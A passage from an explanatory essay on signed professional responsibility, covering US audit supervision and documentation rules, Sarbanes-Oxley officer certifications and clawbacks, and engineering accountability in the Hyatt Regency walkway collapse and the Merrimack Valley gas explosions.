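- the evidence supports the opinion;
- the team has identified and made the communications that the rules require, such as those to the audit committee.

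She should at least read the records of significant findings and whatever the second partner has to review. In the toolmaker's case, she would probably study the analysis of December sales closely, but she would not have to open the 120 invoices.

The PCAOB requires an audit partner to supervise more or less closely depending on the company's size and complexity, the work assigned, the risk of material misstatement, and the knowledge and ability of each team member. A trainee who tests December sales needs more supervision than an experienced manager who tests office rent. California asks an engineer to explain the engineering decisions made on her part of a project, whereas an audit partner can leave many small decisions to others if she has good reason to trust how they made them.

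She also answers for work that she could not do herself. The toolmaker owes pensions to its retired workers, and an actuary at the audit firm helps to check the estimate of their cost. The team and the actuary must agree on and document who will test the data and who will evaluate the assumptions and methods. The team then compares the actuary's findings with its other evidence and with what it knows of the company. If the findings contradict the toolmaker's figure, or if the actuary's report contains disclaimers that limit its use, the team ordinarily has to do more work. These checks should catch an assumption that workers retire at 50 when the toolmaker's own records show that they leave at 65, but they could easily miss an error deep in the actuary's model.

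If a local firm audits the toolmaker's factory in Mexico, the lead auditor must give it written instructions on the scope of its work, the risks and the tolerable misstatement. The lead auditor reviews the local firm's planned procedures, then obtains a written affirmation that the firm followed the instructions or an explanation of where it did not. This affirmation resembles a sub-certification, but the lead auditor must also review documentation of the work. If the local firm supervises a third firm, the lead auditor must evaluate that supervision and can consider it when deciding how much of the third firm's work to review.

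### A file that a stranger could follow

The documentation standard requires the file to contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also be clear from the file who did and reviewed each piece of work, and when. The experienced auditor must have studied the client's industry but need not know the client. The PCAOB adapted this test from one that the US General Accounting Office, a congressional agency, used for government audits.

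The file must include evidence against the team's conclusions. Suppose a warehouse manager tells a trainee that customers returned a large December shipment in January, and the team decides after enquiries that the sale was valid. If the matter was significant, the file must record what the manager said and what the team did about it. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document that too. A later reader can learn much more from such a file than from an engineer's final drawings. But the rule covers only information that the auditor has identified as inconsistent, so the manager's remark may never reach the file if the trainee did not understand its significance.

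The team must finish its procedures and the partner must finish her review before the firm releases the report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45 before the changes the PCAOB set out in the Federal Register (2024). The shorter deadline applied first to firms that audit more than 100 public companies and to other firms a year later. After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and any addition must show its date, author and reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years. If someone later questions whether the team performed a test, an oral explanation alone does not count as persuasive evidence that it did.

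### The second partner's review

The toolmaker cannot use the audit report until a second reviewer has approved it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this engagement quality reviewer must be a partner in the firm or the equivalent, or come from outside the firm. He must know enough to lead the audit himself. Except at some small firms, he cannot have been the toolmaker's engagement partner in either of the two previous audits. He should not make decisions for the team, because he would then be reviewing his own judgment.

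He discusses the audit with the partner and her team and reads the documents he needs. He evaluates their judgments about materiality, the significant risks and any errors the toolmaker has not corrected, and he reviews their evaluation of the firm's independence. He must also evaluate their response to significant risks he has identified.

The engagement quality reviewer may approve the report only if, after reviewing the audit with due professional care, he is not aware of a significant deficiency in it. Such a deficiency could be a lack of evidence, a wrong conclusion, an inappropriate report or a firm that is not independent. His approval therefore depends on what he knows, but the requirement of care means that he cannot use ignorance as an excuse if reading the file would have corrected it.

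The reviewer has not spent months with the client's finance staff, so he may question an explanation that the team has come to accept. But he depends heavily on what the team wrote down and what it tells him, so he is much more likely to notice a poor judgment than a test that somebody recorded but never performed. If he belongs to the same firm, he may also share its interest in keeping the client.

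### Whose name goes on the report

Only the firm signs a US audit report, and the report does not have to name the engagement partner. The firm names her in Form AP, a separate filing that the public can search on the PCAOB's website. The PCAOB adopted the form and the rule behind it, Rule 3211, on 15 December 2015, according to an SEC notice. Firms normally have 35 days to file the form after the company first files the audit report with the SEC. They must also name any other firm that did at least 5% of the audit hours, so the toolmaker's investors could find out about a Mexican firm that did 12%.

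The PCAOB had first considered a personal signature in 2009. Supporters expected partners to take more care over reports they signed in their own names. Opponents replied that the firm already took responsibility for the opinion, and worried that partners would face more lawsuits. Under US securities law, an expert whose report a company uses in a prospectus must consent to that use and can be liable to investors. The PCAOB later proposed printing the partner's name in the report without a signature, and finally chose the separate form.

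In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires the senior statutory auditor, the British term for the engagement partner, to sign in her own name on behalf of the firm. The Act provides that being named does not in itself add to her civil liability. An EU directive of the same year requires a signature from at least the auditor who carried out the audit on the firm's behalf. Both laws allow exceptions where publishing the name would endanger the auditor.

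In both systems, investors can learn which partner led the audit, and the regulator can discipline her. The signature makes her responsibility more visible, and researchers have since studied whether it changes how partners work.

### Certifying the firm's own controls

The two partners review one audit, but their firm may sign hundreds of others. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard on the quality controls that a firm applies to all its audits. A firm must identify the risks to the quality of its work, respond to them, and evaluate every year whether its quality control system is effective. It reports the result to the regulator on Form QC, which is not public (PCAOB, 2024). The 2024 version required the person with ultimate responsibility for the system, normally the firm's chief executive, to certify the evaluation together with the person who ran the system. The head of an audit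 firm would then sign for a system much as Tim Cook did at Apple, although investors could not read the certificate.

QC 1000 is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, a year late. The SEC approved it in September 2024, and the original timetable in the Federal Register (2025) required firms to file their first reports by 30 November 2026. In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the standard and left its interim quality-control standards in force. CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard* notes that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a professional body, wrote those interim standards before the PCAOB was created in 2002.

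On 9 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000 before any firm had to comply with it. The vote was unanimous and followed complaints from audit firms about cost (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). They do not change the standard's December effective date (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes*).

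The amendments no longer require registered firms with no relevant audits to design a full control system. Investors lose little from this, because such a firm signs nothing they rely on. They may lose more from the removal of the external quality-control function, under which the largest firms would have had an outsider evaluate the judgments behind their self-assessment. A firm that finds a defect in one audit now has to check other audits for it only if the defect led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. The amendments also let firms divide certain roles in the system among several people or give them to outsiders. That may suit how large firms operate, but it could make it harder to establish who should answer for a failure.

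Early in 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 47 years at EY, to chair the PCAOB until October 2030. It also appointed three new members, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors", according to CFO Dive. The SEC controls the PCAOB's budget and approved a 9.4% cut for 2026, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*.

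Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' control systems, with QC 1000 as the foundation, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. His main example, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, is the audit firm Marcum, which regulators penalised in 2023 over its audits of companies formed to raise money and buy other businesses. Marcum had grown faster than its capacity, and he argued that failures in its control system caused poor supervision, documentation and second reviews in individual audits.

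His example supports looking for causes across a whole firm, since correcting one bad file would not have fixed Marcum's staffing. But the failures appeared in the files, and inspectors who mostly read a firm's account of its own controls would rely, as the second partner did, on what the firm chose to write down.

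## The officer's certification under Sarbanes-Oxley

The chief executives and chief financial officers of US public companies have certified their companies' control systems since August 2002. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the SEC 30 days to write a rule requiring them to certify each quarterly and annual report. Both officers had been signing the annual report since 1980, according to *'Shock Therapy' for Aktiengesellschaften* (Hollister, 2005), and investors could already sue them for deceit. The new certificate added statements about what they had done before signing.

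The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the release that put section 302 into effect, prohibits any change to the certification's text, even one that seems inconsequential. Officers also cannot delegate the signature. A chief executive who disagrees with a clause must get the report or the controls changed, or refuse to sign.

Congress made no exception for foreign companies that report to the SEC. German companies objected strongly, and at least one withdrew its registration. German law makes a company's management board collectively responsible for running it, and a rule that singled out two people fitted badly with that principle. Hollister still thought the benefits to investors, and to the companies that stayed, outweighed the costs.

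### What the officers certify

The invented toolmaker's chief executive first certifies that she has reviewed the report. Rule 13a-14, which requires the certification, does not define "review". When the SEC estimated the paperwork involved, it described the task as "reading and thinking critically" about each report and allowed five hours for a foreign company's annual report. She could probably read the report carefully in that time, but she could not trace its figures to their sources, which the clause does not require.

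She next certifies that, based on her knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that readers need to avoid being misled. This covers the text as well as the figures. If the report describes the toolmaker's relations with its largest retail customer as good, and she knows that the retailer is about to drop its products, she cannot truthfully sign.

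Her third statement, also limited to her knowledge, is that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects. An auditor gives a similar opinion, but judges fairness by generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US accounting rules. The SEC left any mention of those principles out of the officers' certificate because it believed Congress intended a broader standard, which includes choosing suitable accounting policies and adding whatever else investors need for a complete picture. Suppose the toolmaker offered shops a discount in December to take six months' stock at once. Each sale could comply with the accounting rules, but a reader who did not know about the discount might expect sales to keep growing. The chief executive would have to make sure that the report explained the discount.

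In the fourth statement, which omits the words "based on my knowledge", the officers certify that they are responsible for two overlapping systems of controls. Disclosure controls and procedures gather everything the report must contain, including non-financial matters such as a lawsuit over a faulty product. Internal control over financial reporting is meant to keep the accounts reliable. The SEC added this second system to the certificate's wording in rules published in the Federal Register (2003). The officers state that they designed both systems or supervised their design, and that the disclosure controls should bring material information to them. They also state that they have evaluated whether the disclosure controls work and have presented their conclusions in the report.

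Rule 13a-15 (*Controls and procedures* in the eCFR) imposes matching duties on the company. Management must evaluate the disclosure controls at the end of every quarter and the controls over financial reporting at the end of every year, and both officers must take part each time. The annual evaluation must follow a recognised framework that its publisher has opened to public comment.

Finally, the officers certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal control and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. A warehouse worker who steals stock would probably not count, but an accounts clerk who approves a false $500 invoice could. The small sum matters less because the clerk could also hide a much larger fraud.

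According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), officers of newly listed companies may omit certain language about internal control over financial reporting from their certifications until the requirement applies to the company, which is normally in its second annual report. If Anthropic completes its planned listing, its officers could use this exception, but they would still have to certify its disclosure controls from the first report.

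### When an officer did not know

Suppose the toolmaker's head of sales gives a retailer a secret side letter promising to take back any unsold mowers. The toolmaker counts the shipment as a final sale and so materially overstates its profit. The report is therefore false, but that alone does not make the chief executive's certificate false.

If she knew about the letter, her second and third statements were untrue. If she did not know, both could be true, and the fourth becomes the important one. If the company had its legal department read large contracts and asked the sales staff each quarter about side agreements, and the head of sales lied, then the controls were reasonable even though they failed, and her whole certificate could be true. But if nobody ever asked the sales department anything, she cannot rely on her ignorance so easily, because she certified that she had set up and evaluated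 a system for learning about such matters.

The knowledge qualifier therefore excuses an officer from knowing every fact, but the controls clause makes her responsible for the system that should have reported those facts to her. A later investigator may struggle to tell whether the system was poor or a determined liar defeated a good one. Reasonable assurance allows for some failures, so the side letter alone does not prove that the controls were defective.

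Courts have been reluctant to infer intent from the certificate in private fraud suits. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), investors accused a healthcare company of pushing surplus products onto its distributors and argued that the officers' certificates showed intent to deceive. A federal appeals court held that a certificate supports such an inference only if the signer was severely reckless, for example because glaring accounting irregularities or other "red flags" should have made him suspicious. Otherwise every accounting error at a public company would become evidence of fraud, since officers certify every report.

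The trial judge in *In re Watchguard* (2006) acknowledged the investors' argument that Congress had meant to defeat a "head-in-the-sand" defence. He agreed that the certificate made it somewhat more reasonable to see an officer's ignorance as deliberate recklessness, but he still required other facts. *SOX 302 Certifications*, a 2007 survey by the New York lawyer Robert Zito, found that most courts ruled similarly, although a few let cases continue when investors combined the certificates with other evidence.

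The SEC can bring a civil case over a false certificate without meeting the standard required of private plaintiffs, and it can seek to bar an unfit officer from running any public company. But it rarely sues over the certificate alone, so the controls clause is enforced less broadly than it is written.

### Section 906, the criminal certificate

Officers sign a second certificate because Congress added a separate white-collar crime bill to the same Act. Under section 906, they state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's financial condition and results. This certificate does not mention controls, and the statutory wording omits the phrase "based on my knowledge."

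Hollister notes that omission and describes the lower criminal penalty as applying to an officer who certifies a faulty report. The statute's penalty clause also requires the officer to certify "knowing that the periodic report accompanying the statement does not comport" with section 906. Without that requirement, an honest chief executive could go to prison for a bookkeeper's mistake. *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) is closer to the text, referring to "knowing or willful violations".

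An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the officer "willfully certifies" the report with the same knowledge. Since both penalties already require that knowledge, "willfully" probably means that the officer also knew that certifying the report was unlawful. An officer who knowingly left out a required item but sincerely believed he could still sign might face only the lower maximum. The distinction is narrow, because few people who know that a report is false will think they may certify it.

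To convict an officer under section 906, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer knew the certified report did not meet the section's requirements. A jury acquitted the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. Federal courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but only if the prosecution shows that the officer suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. An officer who simply failed to ask questions will usually avoid liability under section 906, but may still face a civil case over the company's controls.

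### Returning pay: section 304 and *SEC v. Jensen*

Section 304 can make officers repay their bonuses even if they did nothing wrong. It applies when misconduct causes a company to break the financial reporting rules materially and to issue a restatement, a corrected version of its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company any bonus or other incentive or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts. They must also hand over any profits from selling its shares in that period.

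Suppose the toolmaker's chief executive received a $900,000 bonus two months after the accounts came out and made a $400,000 profit selling shares that autumn. If the side letter forces a restatement, she must repay both, a total of $1.3 million. Only the SEC can enforce this repayment, and it may exempt people from it.

The statute does not specify whose misconduct can require an executive to repay compensation. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million without accusing him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud. He settled in 2011 for $2.8 million, so the question was left to other courts.

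The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, settled the question for its region in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016). Peter Jensen was the chief executive of Basin Water, a California company that sold equipment for cleaning groundwater, and Thomas Tekulve was its chief financial officer. The SEC alleged that the company had improperly recorded millions of dollars in revenue. Basin restated its accounts in 2009. After a trial without a jury, the judge found for both men, and the SEC appealed.

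The appeals court sent the case back. It held that signing the certificate is not enough to comply with Rule 13a-14, and that the SEC can also sue an officer whose certificate is false. The court reasoned that a rule satisfied by any signature would not protect investors. An officer needs a sufficient basis for believing the certificate is accurate before he signs.

The court then held that section 304 applies even when the officer did nothing wrong. The words "as a result of misconduct" in the statute describe the company's failure to comply, and Congress did not limit them to misconduct by the two officers. The court also reasoned that the risk of losing their pay gives officers an incentive to build good controls.

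This reading is fair to the extent that section 304 takes back money an officer earned on inflated results. But the section covers the whole bonus, including the part that correct accounts would have justified. A separate SEC rule, which the stock exchanges put into effect in 2023, requires listed companies to recover only the excess pay. It applies to all executive officers and covers three years of pay, whether or not anyone misbehaved.

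### Sub-certification

Neither section 302 nor the SEC's rules require sub-certification. Lawyers, accountants and consultants developed it to support the two officers, and it has no standard form. At a company like the toolmaker, it could work as follows:

1. Soon after the quarter ends, finance and legal staff divide the draft report among the managers who know about each part. The head of sales gets the passages on customers and revenue.
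2. Managers of large units first put questions to their own subordinates and collect signed answers.
3. Each manager reads the assigned part and answers a questionnaire about matters such as side agreements, unrecorded bills, suspected fraud and changes in controls.
4. The manager signs and lists any exceptions.
5. A disclosure committee investigates the exceptions and decides what the report must include. The SEC recommended such a committee in 2002 but did not require one.
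6. The chief executive and chief financial officer question the committee, read the final draft and sign their own certificates.

Larger companies must do all this within 40 days of the end of a quarter.

Its main benefit is bringing information to the officers. The toolmaker's finance staff may not know that side letters exist, and the head of sales may not realise that they affect the accounts. A direct question gives him a reason to mention them. If he hides them, he has lied in writing, which helps show that the officers had a working system and that he defeated it.

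Critics argue that having lower managers sign certifications also pushes blame down. Section 302 does not cover these managers, although the company can dismiss them and the SEC can pursue anyone who falsifies a company's records. A chief executive could use their signatures to blame them for a failure, though Zito doubts that this would protect the executive from liability after a restatement. He also observed that the forms had grown longer and more complex each year, which makes a busy manager more likely to sign without reading. Even a careful manager may hesitate to report an exception that would delay the filing and annoy his boss.

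Zito's example is Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain. The SEC alleged in 2007 that senior executives had exploited a loophole in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to raise the company's earnings and hidden this from investors. Gross revenues rose 118% while costs rose 16.5%. When an analyst worked out what was happening, the shares lost about half their value. The accused executives had all signed sub-certifications. Zito concluded that Sarbanes-Oxley had "failed miserably" at Tenet, but this is too strong, because most of the alleged scheme took place before Congress passed the Act in 2002. The case does show that sub-certification is weak when the people signing are committing the fraud.

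The forms are probably most useful against honest mistakes and against fraud by people below the signers. A company can check whether they work by counting the exceptions managers report. If 60 managers report none for eight quarters in a row, either the company is unusually well run or it is learning little from the forms.

### Proposed changes in 2026

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal published in May, would let companies replace quarterly reports with a half-yearly one on a new Form 10-S. Officers would certify it under sections 302 and 906 just as they certify a quarterly report, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*. They would make the same statements, but twice a year instead of four times. The SEC has asked for comments on how often officers should certify disclosure controls, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional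 Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes.

Companies that chose the option could still publish first- and third-quarter results in earnings releases on Form 8-K, which needs no officer certification, although the anti-fraud rules would still apply. Managers would also answer the questions that precede a certificate less often, so bad news might take longer to reach the officers. The option would save time, but Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) concludes that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. It was still a proposal in late November. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) forecasts final versions of the SEC's main pending rules in early 2027.

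Another proposal from May would leave the officers' certificate unchanged but exempt many companies from an outside check on it, the auditor's separate opinion on their internal controls. The SEC estimates that 26.7% of reporting companies would become newly exempt, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. In all, 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Officers at exempt companies would certify controls on which no auditor gives an opinion, although auditors would still examine the accounts.

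### How much the officer must understand

An officer can certify with much less technical understanding than an engineer needs to pass California's questioning. The toolmaker's chief executive could truthfully certify its accounts even if she couldn't explain how the actuary calculated the pension debt, as long as she had no reason to doubt the result and had a sound system for producing it.

An audit partner needs more technical knowledge than the certifying officer, and the audit team must leave a file that an experienced auditor from outside the engagement could follow. The company must keep evidence to support its annual assessment of internal control, but no rule requires the chief executive to record which pages she read or what she asked before signing. She may have no notes, even though they may be her best defence if she is later accused of signing without checking.

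The officer does need to understand her organisation well enough to know which people are likely to learn something that matters to investors, and why they might keep it to themselves. She also has more power than either of the other signers to act on what she learns, because she can order new procedures, move staff or delay the filing. But she evaluates a system that she is responsible for and may be able to override, as Nay did at his Chicago brokerage when he forbade his staff to open his mail.

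## Engineering cases: a seal on unchecked work and work nobody signed for

A certifying officer may rely on managers she has reason to trust if the system behind them is sound. Jack Gillum, a structural engineer, ran his practice in much the same way. According to a 2007 article by Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), he had about ten associate engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, and he left each design to the associate because he could not oversee everything himself. Gillum's seal was on the structural drawings for the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, two walkways fell into a lobby that held between 1,500 and 2,000 people. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186.

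### From one rod to two

Three walkways crossed the hotel's atrium. The fourth-floor walkway ran directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the atrium roof through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one. At each walkway, every rod passed through a hollow steel cross-beam (a box beam) that rested on a nut on the rod.

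Suppose each walkway puts a load W on each of its six connections. In the original design, each rod carried 2W above the fourth floor, but the fourth-floor connection carried only W, because the lower walkway's load went up the rod to the roof without passing through the upper walkway's beams.

Havens Steel Company, which made the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods. One set would run from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang from the fourth-floor beams and hold up the second-floor walkway. The upper rods would still carry 2W, but the nut under each fourth-floor beam would now have to support both walkways, so the load on that connection would rise from W to 2W.

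The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, studied the failure in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982). It found that the connection as first designed had 60% of the capacity that the city's building code required, and the connection as built had 31%. The change left the connection about as strong but doubled the strength it needed.

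The design was therefore well below the legal standard before Havens proposed anything. Even the third-floor walkway, which stayed up that night, had a "high probability" of failing during the building's life. The connections had no backup, so if one failed, the whole walkway would fall.

### Who checked what

*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), in which the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the loss of the engineers' licences, describes in detail what each person did.

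Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer at Gillum's firm, G.C.E., was in direct charge of the hotel's structural design. He had never designed a similar walkway system. By custom, a structural engineer could either design a steel connection himself or leave it to the fabricator, and he indicated his choice by how he drew it. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the box-beam connections. But his drawings looked finished, and they left out loads that had appeared on his own preliminary sketches. Havens reasonably assumed that Duncan had designed the connections, so nobody designed them. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, considers this ambiguity the first of many errors. Gillum then sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had.

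Havens asked by telephone to change the rods. According to Hoke, Duncan agreed, expecting a written request that never came. Havens then had a sudden increase in work and passed the shop drawings, from which a fabricator makes the parts, to an outside firm. The detailer there also believed that someone had already designed the connection, and did no calculations.

An architect contacted Duncan to verify that the two-rod arrangement was safe, and Duncan assured him that it was. The engineers later argued that this conversation had been about the walkways' appearance, but the court found it hard to see why an architect would consult a structural engineer about that. Duncan also testified that he had done a necessary calculation of shear in the beam, but it was missing from the firm's files, where it would normally have been kept. An auditor who claimed to have performed a test that was missing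 from her file would have the same difficulty showing that she had done it.

The shop drawings came back to G.C.E. for approval. The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of every connection of this type. A technician compared the sizes and materials of the steel members with the design drawings. He asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Duncan did not sketch the fourth-floor connection or work out how its parts fitted together. He and Gillum approved the drawings. The technician had noticed the change that mattered most but depended on an engineer to work out its effect.

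The engineers had one more opportunity to find the error. The atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. While investigating the collapse, the engineers discovered mistakes in their own drawings for other parts of the atrium, so the owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised the owner's representative that he would inspect all of the hotel's connections himself. The construction manager specifically asked for an inspection of the walkways and their connections, and Duncan told him it had been done. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, and Gillum read the report without objecting. In fact the engineers had checked only the roof steel. The report left the owner with no obvious reason to ask for another check.

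### What the court held about the seal

A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision. The engineers disputed only five of its 180 numbered findings of fact. The licensing board then revoked Duncan's and Gillum's licences and the firm's certificate to practise, and the appeals court upheld all three revocations.

Gillum's main defence was that he could not be responsible for shop drawings that another company's employees had prepared, since he had no authority over them. But responsible charge requires an engineer to control the work he seals, and the board treated Gillum's lack of control as a failure to do what his seal required.

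The court sided with the board because Missouri's statute made an engineer who sealed any plan for a project responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none. He was responsible for Havens's shop drawings, even though they came after his seal, because they were part of the same project. The custom of leaving connections to fabricators did not change this, since a custom cannot override a statute. The court also noted that fabricators' employees needed no licence, and thought it inconceivable that legislators had meant licensed engineers to escape responsibility by relying on unlicensed ones.

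The court also held that Gillum was subject to discipline for Duncan's faults as well as his own. He objected that a licence is personal. The judges answered that discipline exists to protect the public, not to punish, and that the statute placed responsibility on one identified engineer. This part of the ruling is harder to defend as a general rule, because revoking a principal's licence for one employee's carelessness protects the public only if the principal chose or supervised that employee badly. It made little difference in Gillum's case, because the commission had also found him personally grossly negligent for sealing a drawing that nobody had reviewed.

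Missouri's definition of gross negligence was harder to meet than that of some other states, which require only an extreme departure from ordinary care. The commission required "conscious indifference to a professional duty", which the court considered much the same as recklessness. The court inferred the engineers' indifference from their conduct as a whole and from the danger. It reasoned that a lapse that would be only an oversight on a harmless detail could be conscious indifference when heavy walkways hung above a hotel's main gathering place.

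The court also held that the engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. The breach was complete, at the latest, when the defective design went into the building with their approval. But the board probably would not have discovered that a drawing had gone unread in a hotel that was still standing. It filed its complaint in February 1984, two and a half years after the collapse.

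The court reversed one of the commission's findings, that Gillum was guilty of misconduct over the atrium recheck, because the board had never charged him with it. But the judges said the evidence fully supported the finding, and they still used it to assess his attitude to his responsibilities. His refusal to accept responsibility for the whole structure also counted against him, as unprofessional conduct.

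Rechtien concludes that an internal policy a firm ignores may be worse than no policy, because the court cited G.C.E.'s own checking procedure against the firm. A firm that took this conclusion too literally would put fewer of its checks in writing. But the court also described shop-drawing review as a universally accepted part of the design engineer's job, so G.C.E. would probably have lost even without the policy.

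ASCE was more lenient. Its professional conduct committee rejected the argument that each person was responsible only for his own part of the work, and recommended expelling the engineer of record. The board found him "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence or unprofessional conduct, and suspended his membership for three years. Duncan was not a member. The committee's view is closer to the society's code, which then allowed engineers to seal only documents "reviewed or prepared by them". The board might have had some sympathy for a principal with 60 or 70 projects under him, but a workload that large is also a reason to delegate the seal along with the design. Duncan had a licence and could have sealed his own drawings.

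### Several signing engineers and nobody in charge

The Hyatt ruling gave engineers a strong reason to state what they were not responsible for. In *When Specialty Designs Cause Building Disasters*, Circo (2005) argues that the collapse's main legacy was contracts that better protect a project's designers from other people's errors, rather than stricter legal control. He writes that stricter regulation might have prevented the deaths, and that the steel fabricator designed the fatal connections. The commission's findings suggest otherwise on both points, since nobody had designed the connections and Missouri already required the supervision that the engineers failed to provide.

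Disclaimers can also leave gaps in responsibility. In *Responsible Charge*, an article on the website of Minnesota's licensing board, the engineer Daniel Murphy describes a multi-storey car park in an east coast city, which his firm reviewed for another project team. The design called for precast floor slabs, beams, walls and columns on concrete footings. The engineer of record limited his responsibility in writing to everything up to the tops of the footings and piers. The project documents assigned the precast concrete to the manufacturer's own licensed engineer, who took responsibility, also in writing, for the individual components but not for the system they formed. As a result, no licensed engineer was in charge of the structure as a whole. Murphy says it is relatively common in the United States for the manufacturer's engineer to limit responsibility in this way.

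This matters because a building can fail even if each of its parts is strong enough. For example, wind pushes a car park sideways, and someone has to work out how the floors pass that force to the walls and the walls pass it to the footings. Neither engineer had agreed to work this out. Murphy reports that the people running the project quickly corrected the problem once his firm pointed it out.

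Minnesota defines the person in responsible charge as someone who determines design policy, advises the client and supervises subordinates during the work. A rule published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2018) also lets a licensee coordinate an entire project if each discipline certifies its own design, but it does not require a coordinator. Under Missouri's 1978 statute, by contrast, an engineer's seal covered the whole project unless the engineer disclaimed part of it. Two engineers who each disclaimed the other's work could also have left no one responsible for the whole. Clear boundaries would have prevented the misunderstanding between Duncan and Havens, but they also make it necessary for someone to check that the parts work together.

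### Merrimack Valley

On 13 September 2018, a crew was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one in Lawrence, Massachusetts. NiSource's subsidiary Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, the gas utility there, did not need an engineer's seal because state law then exempted public utilities from the requirement.

The local system supplied gas at about half a pound per square inch, the pressure that household appliances use. Regulator stations reduced it to that level from about 75 pounds. Each station had two regulators in series, so that one could take over if the other failed, and each regulator measured the pressure through a small pipe called a sensing line. At one station, half a mile from the work, both sensing lines were still connected to the old main. When the crew shut off that main shortly before 4 p.m., its pressure fell, and both regulators opened further to restore it. The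 gas flowed into the new main, where the sensing lines could not detect it, so the regulators kept opening and released high-pressure gas into the low-pressure system. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. An 18-year-old man died and 22 people went to hospital.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, found that the crew had followed its instructions. *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) traces the disaster to a work plan that did not tell anyone to move the sensing lines before abandoning the old main.

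The field engineer who prepared the plan had about a year's experience when he was given the project and was not yet eligible to take the licensing exam. His supervisor and the director of field engineering, who both held licences, signed off on the plan. Neither was in responsible charge, and the law did not require them to be. The supervisor told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project. The director said that his own reviews were at a higher level and that he left it to the field engineers and their supervisors to make the plans safe.

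Other managers signed a separate review, meant to catch errors and omissions before construction, on three dates between March 2016 and December 2017. The department that maintained the regulators never signed, because the form made its signature optional. Some people at the company knew about the problem. The construction leader who signed all three reviews had emailed the maintenance department in October 2016 about eventually moving the lines, but the person he wrote to had left by the time of the accident. A 2015 company notice warned that isolating a sensing line could cause a "catastrophic event", but its precautions applied only to digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and this work was more than 2,000 feet away.

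The NTSB found that the probable cause was weak engineering management and that the system's inadequate protection against excess pressure contributed. It did not list the missing seal as a cause or a contributing factor, but it had concluded earlier, two months after the accident, that a review by every department and a professional engineer's seal would probably have caught the omission.

Of the two remedies in that conclusion, review by every department looks more important, because the maintenance technicians knew most about the sensing lines. A seal would also have helped, since one engineer would have had to supervise the plan from the start and answer for what was missing from it. An engineer who did that properly would very likely have asked what the regulators were connected to. But the two licensed engineers approved the plan without reading each step, and Gillum's example shows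 that an engineer can also seal a drawing without fully checking it.

Massachusetts changed its law quickly. On 31 December 2018 the governor signed an act, effective immediately, that requires a licensed engineer's stamp on plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The state's utilities department decides which work qualifies. The NTSB had asked the state to end the exemption for all public utility work but accepted the narrower act.

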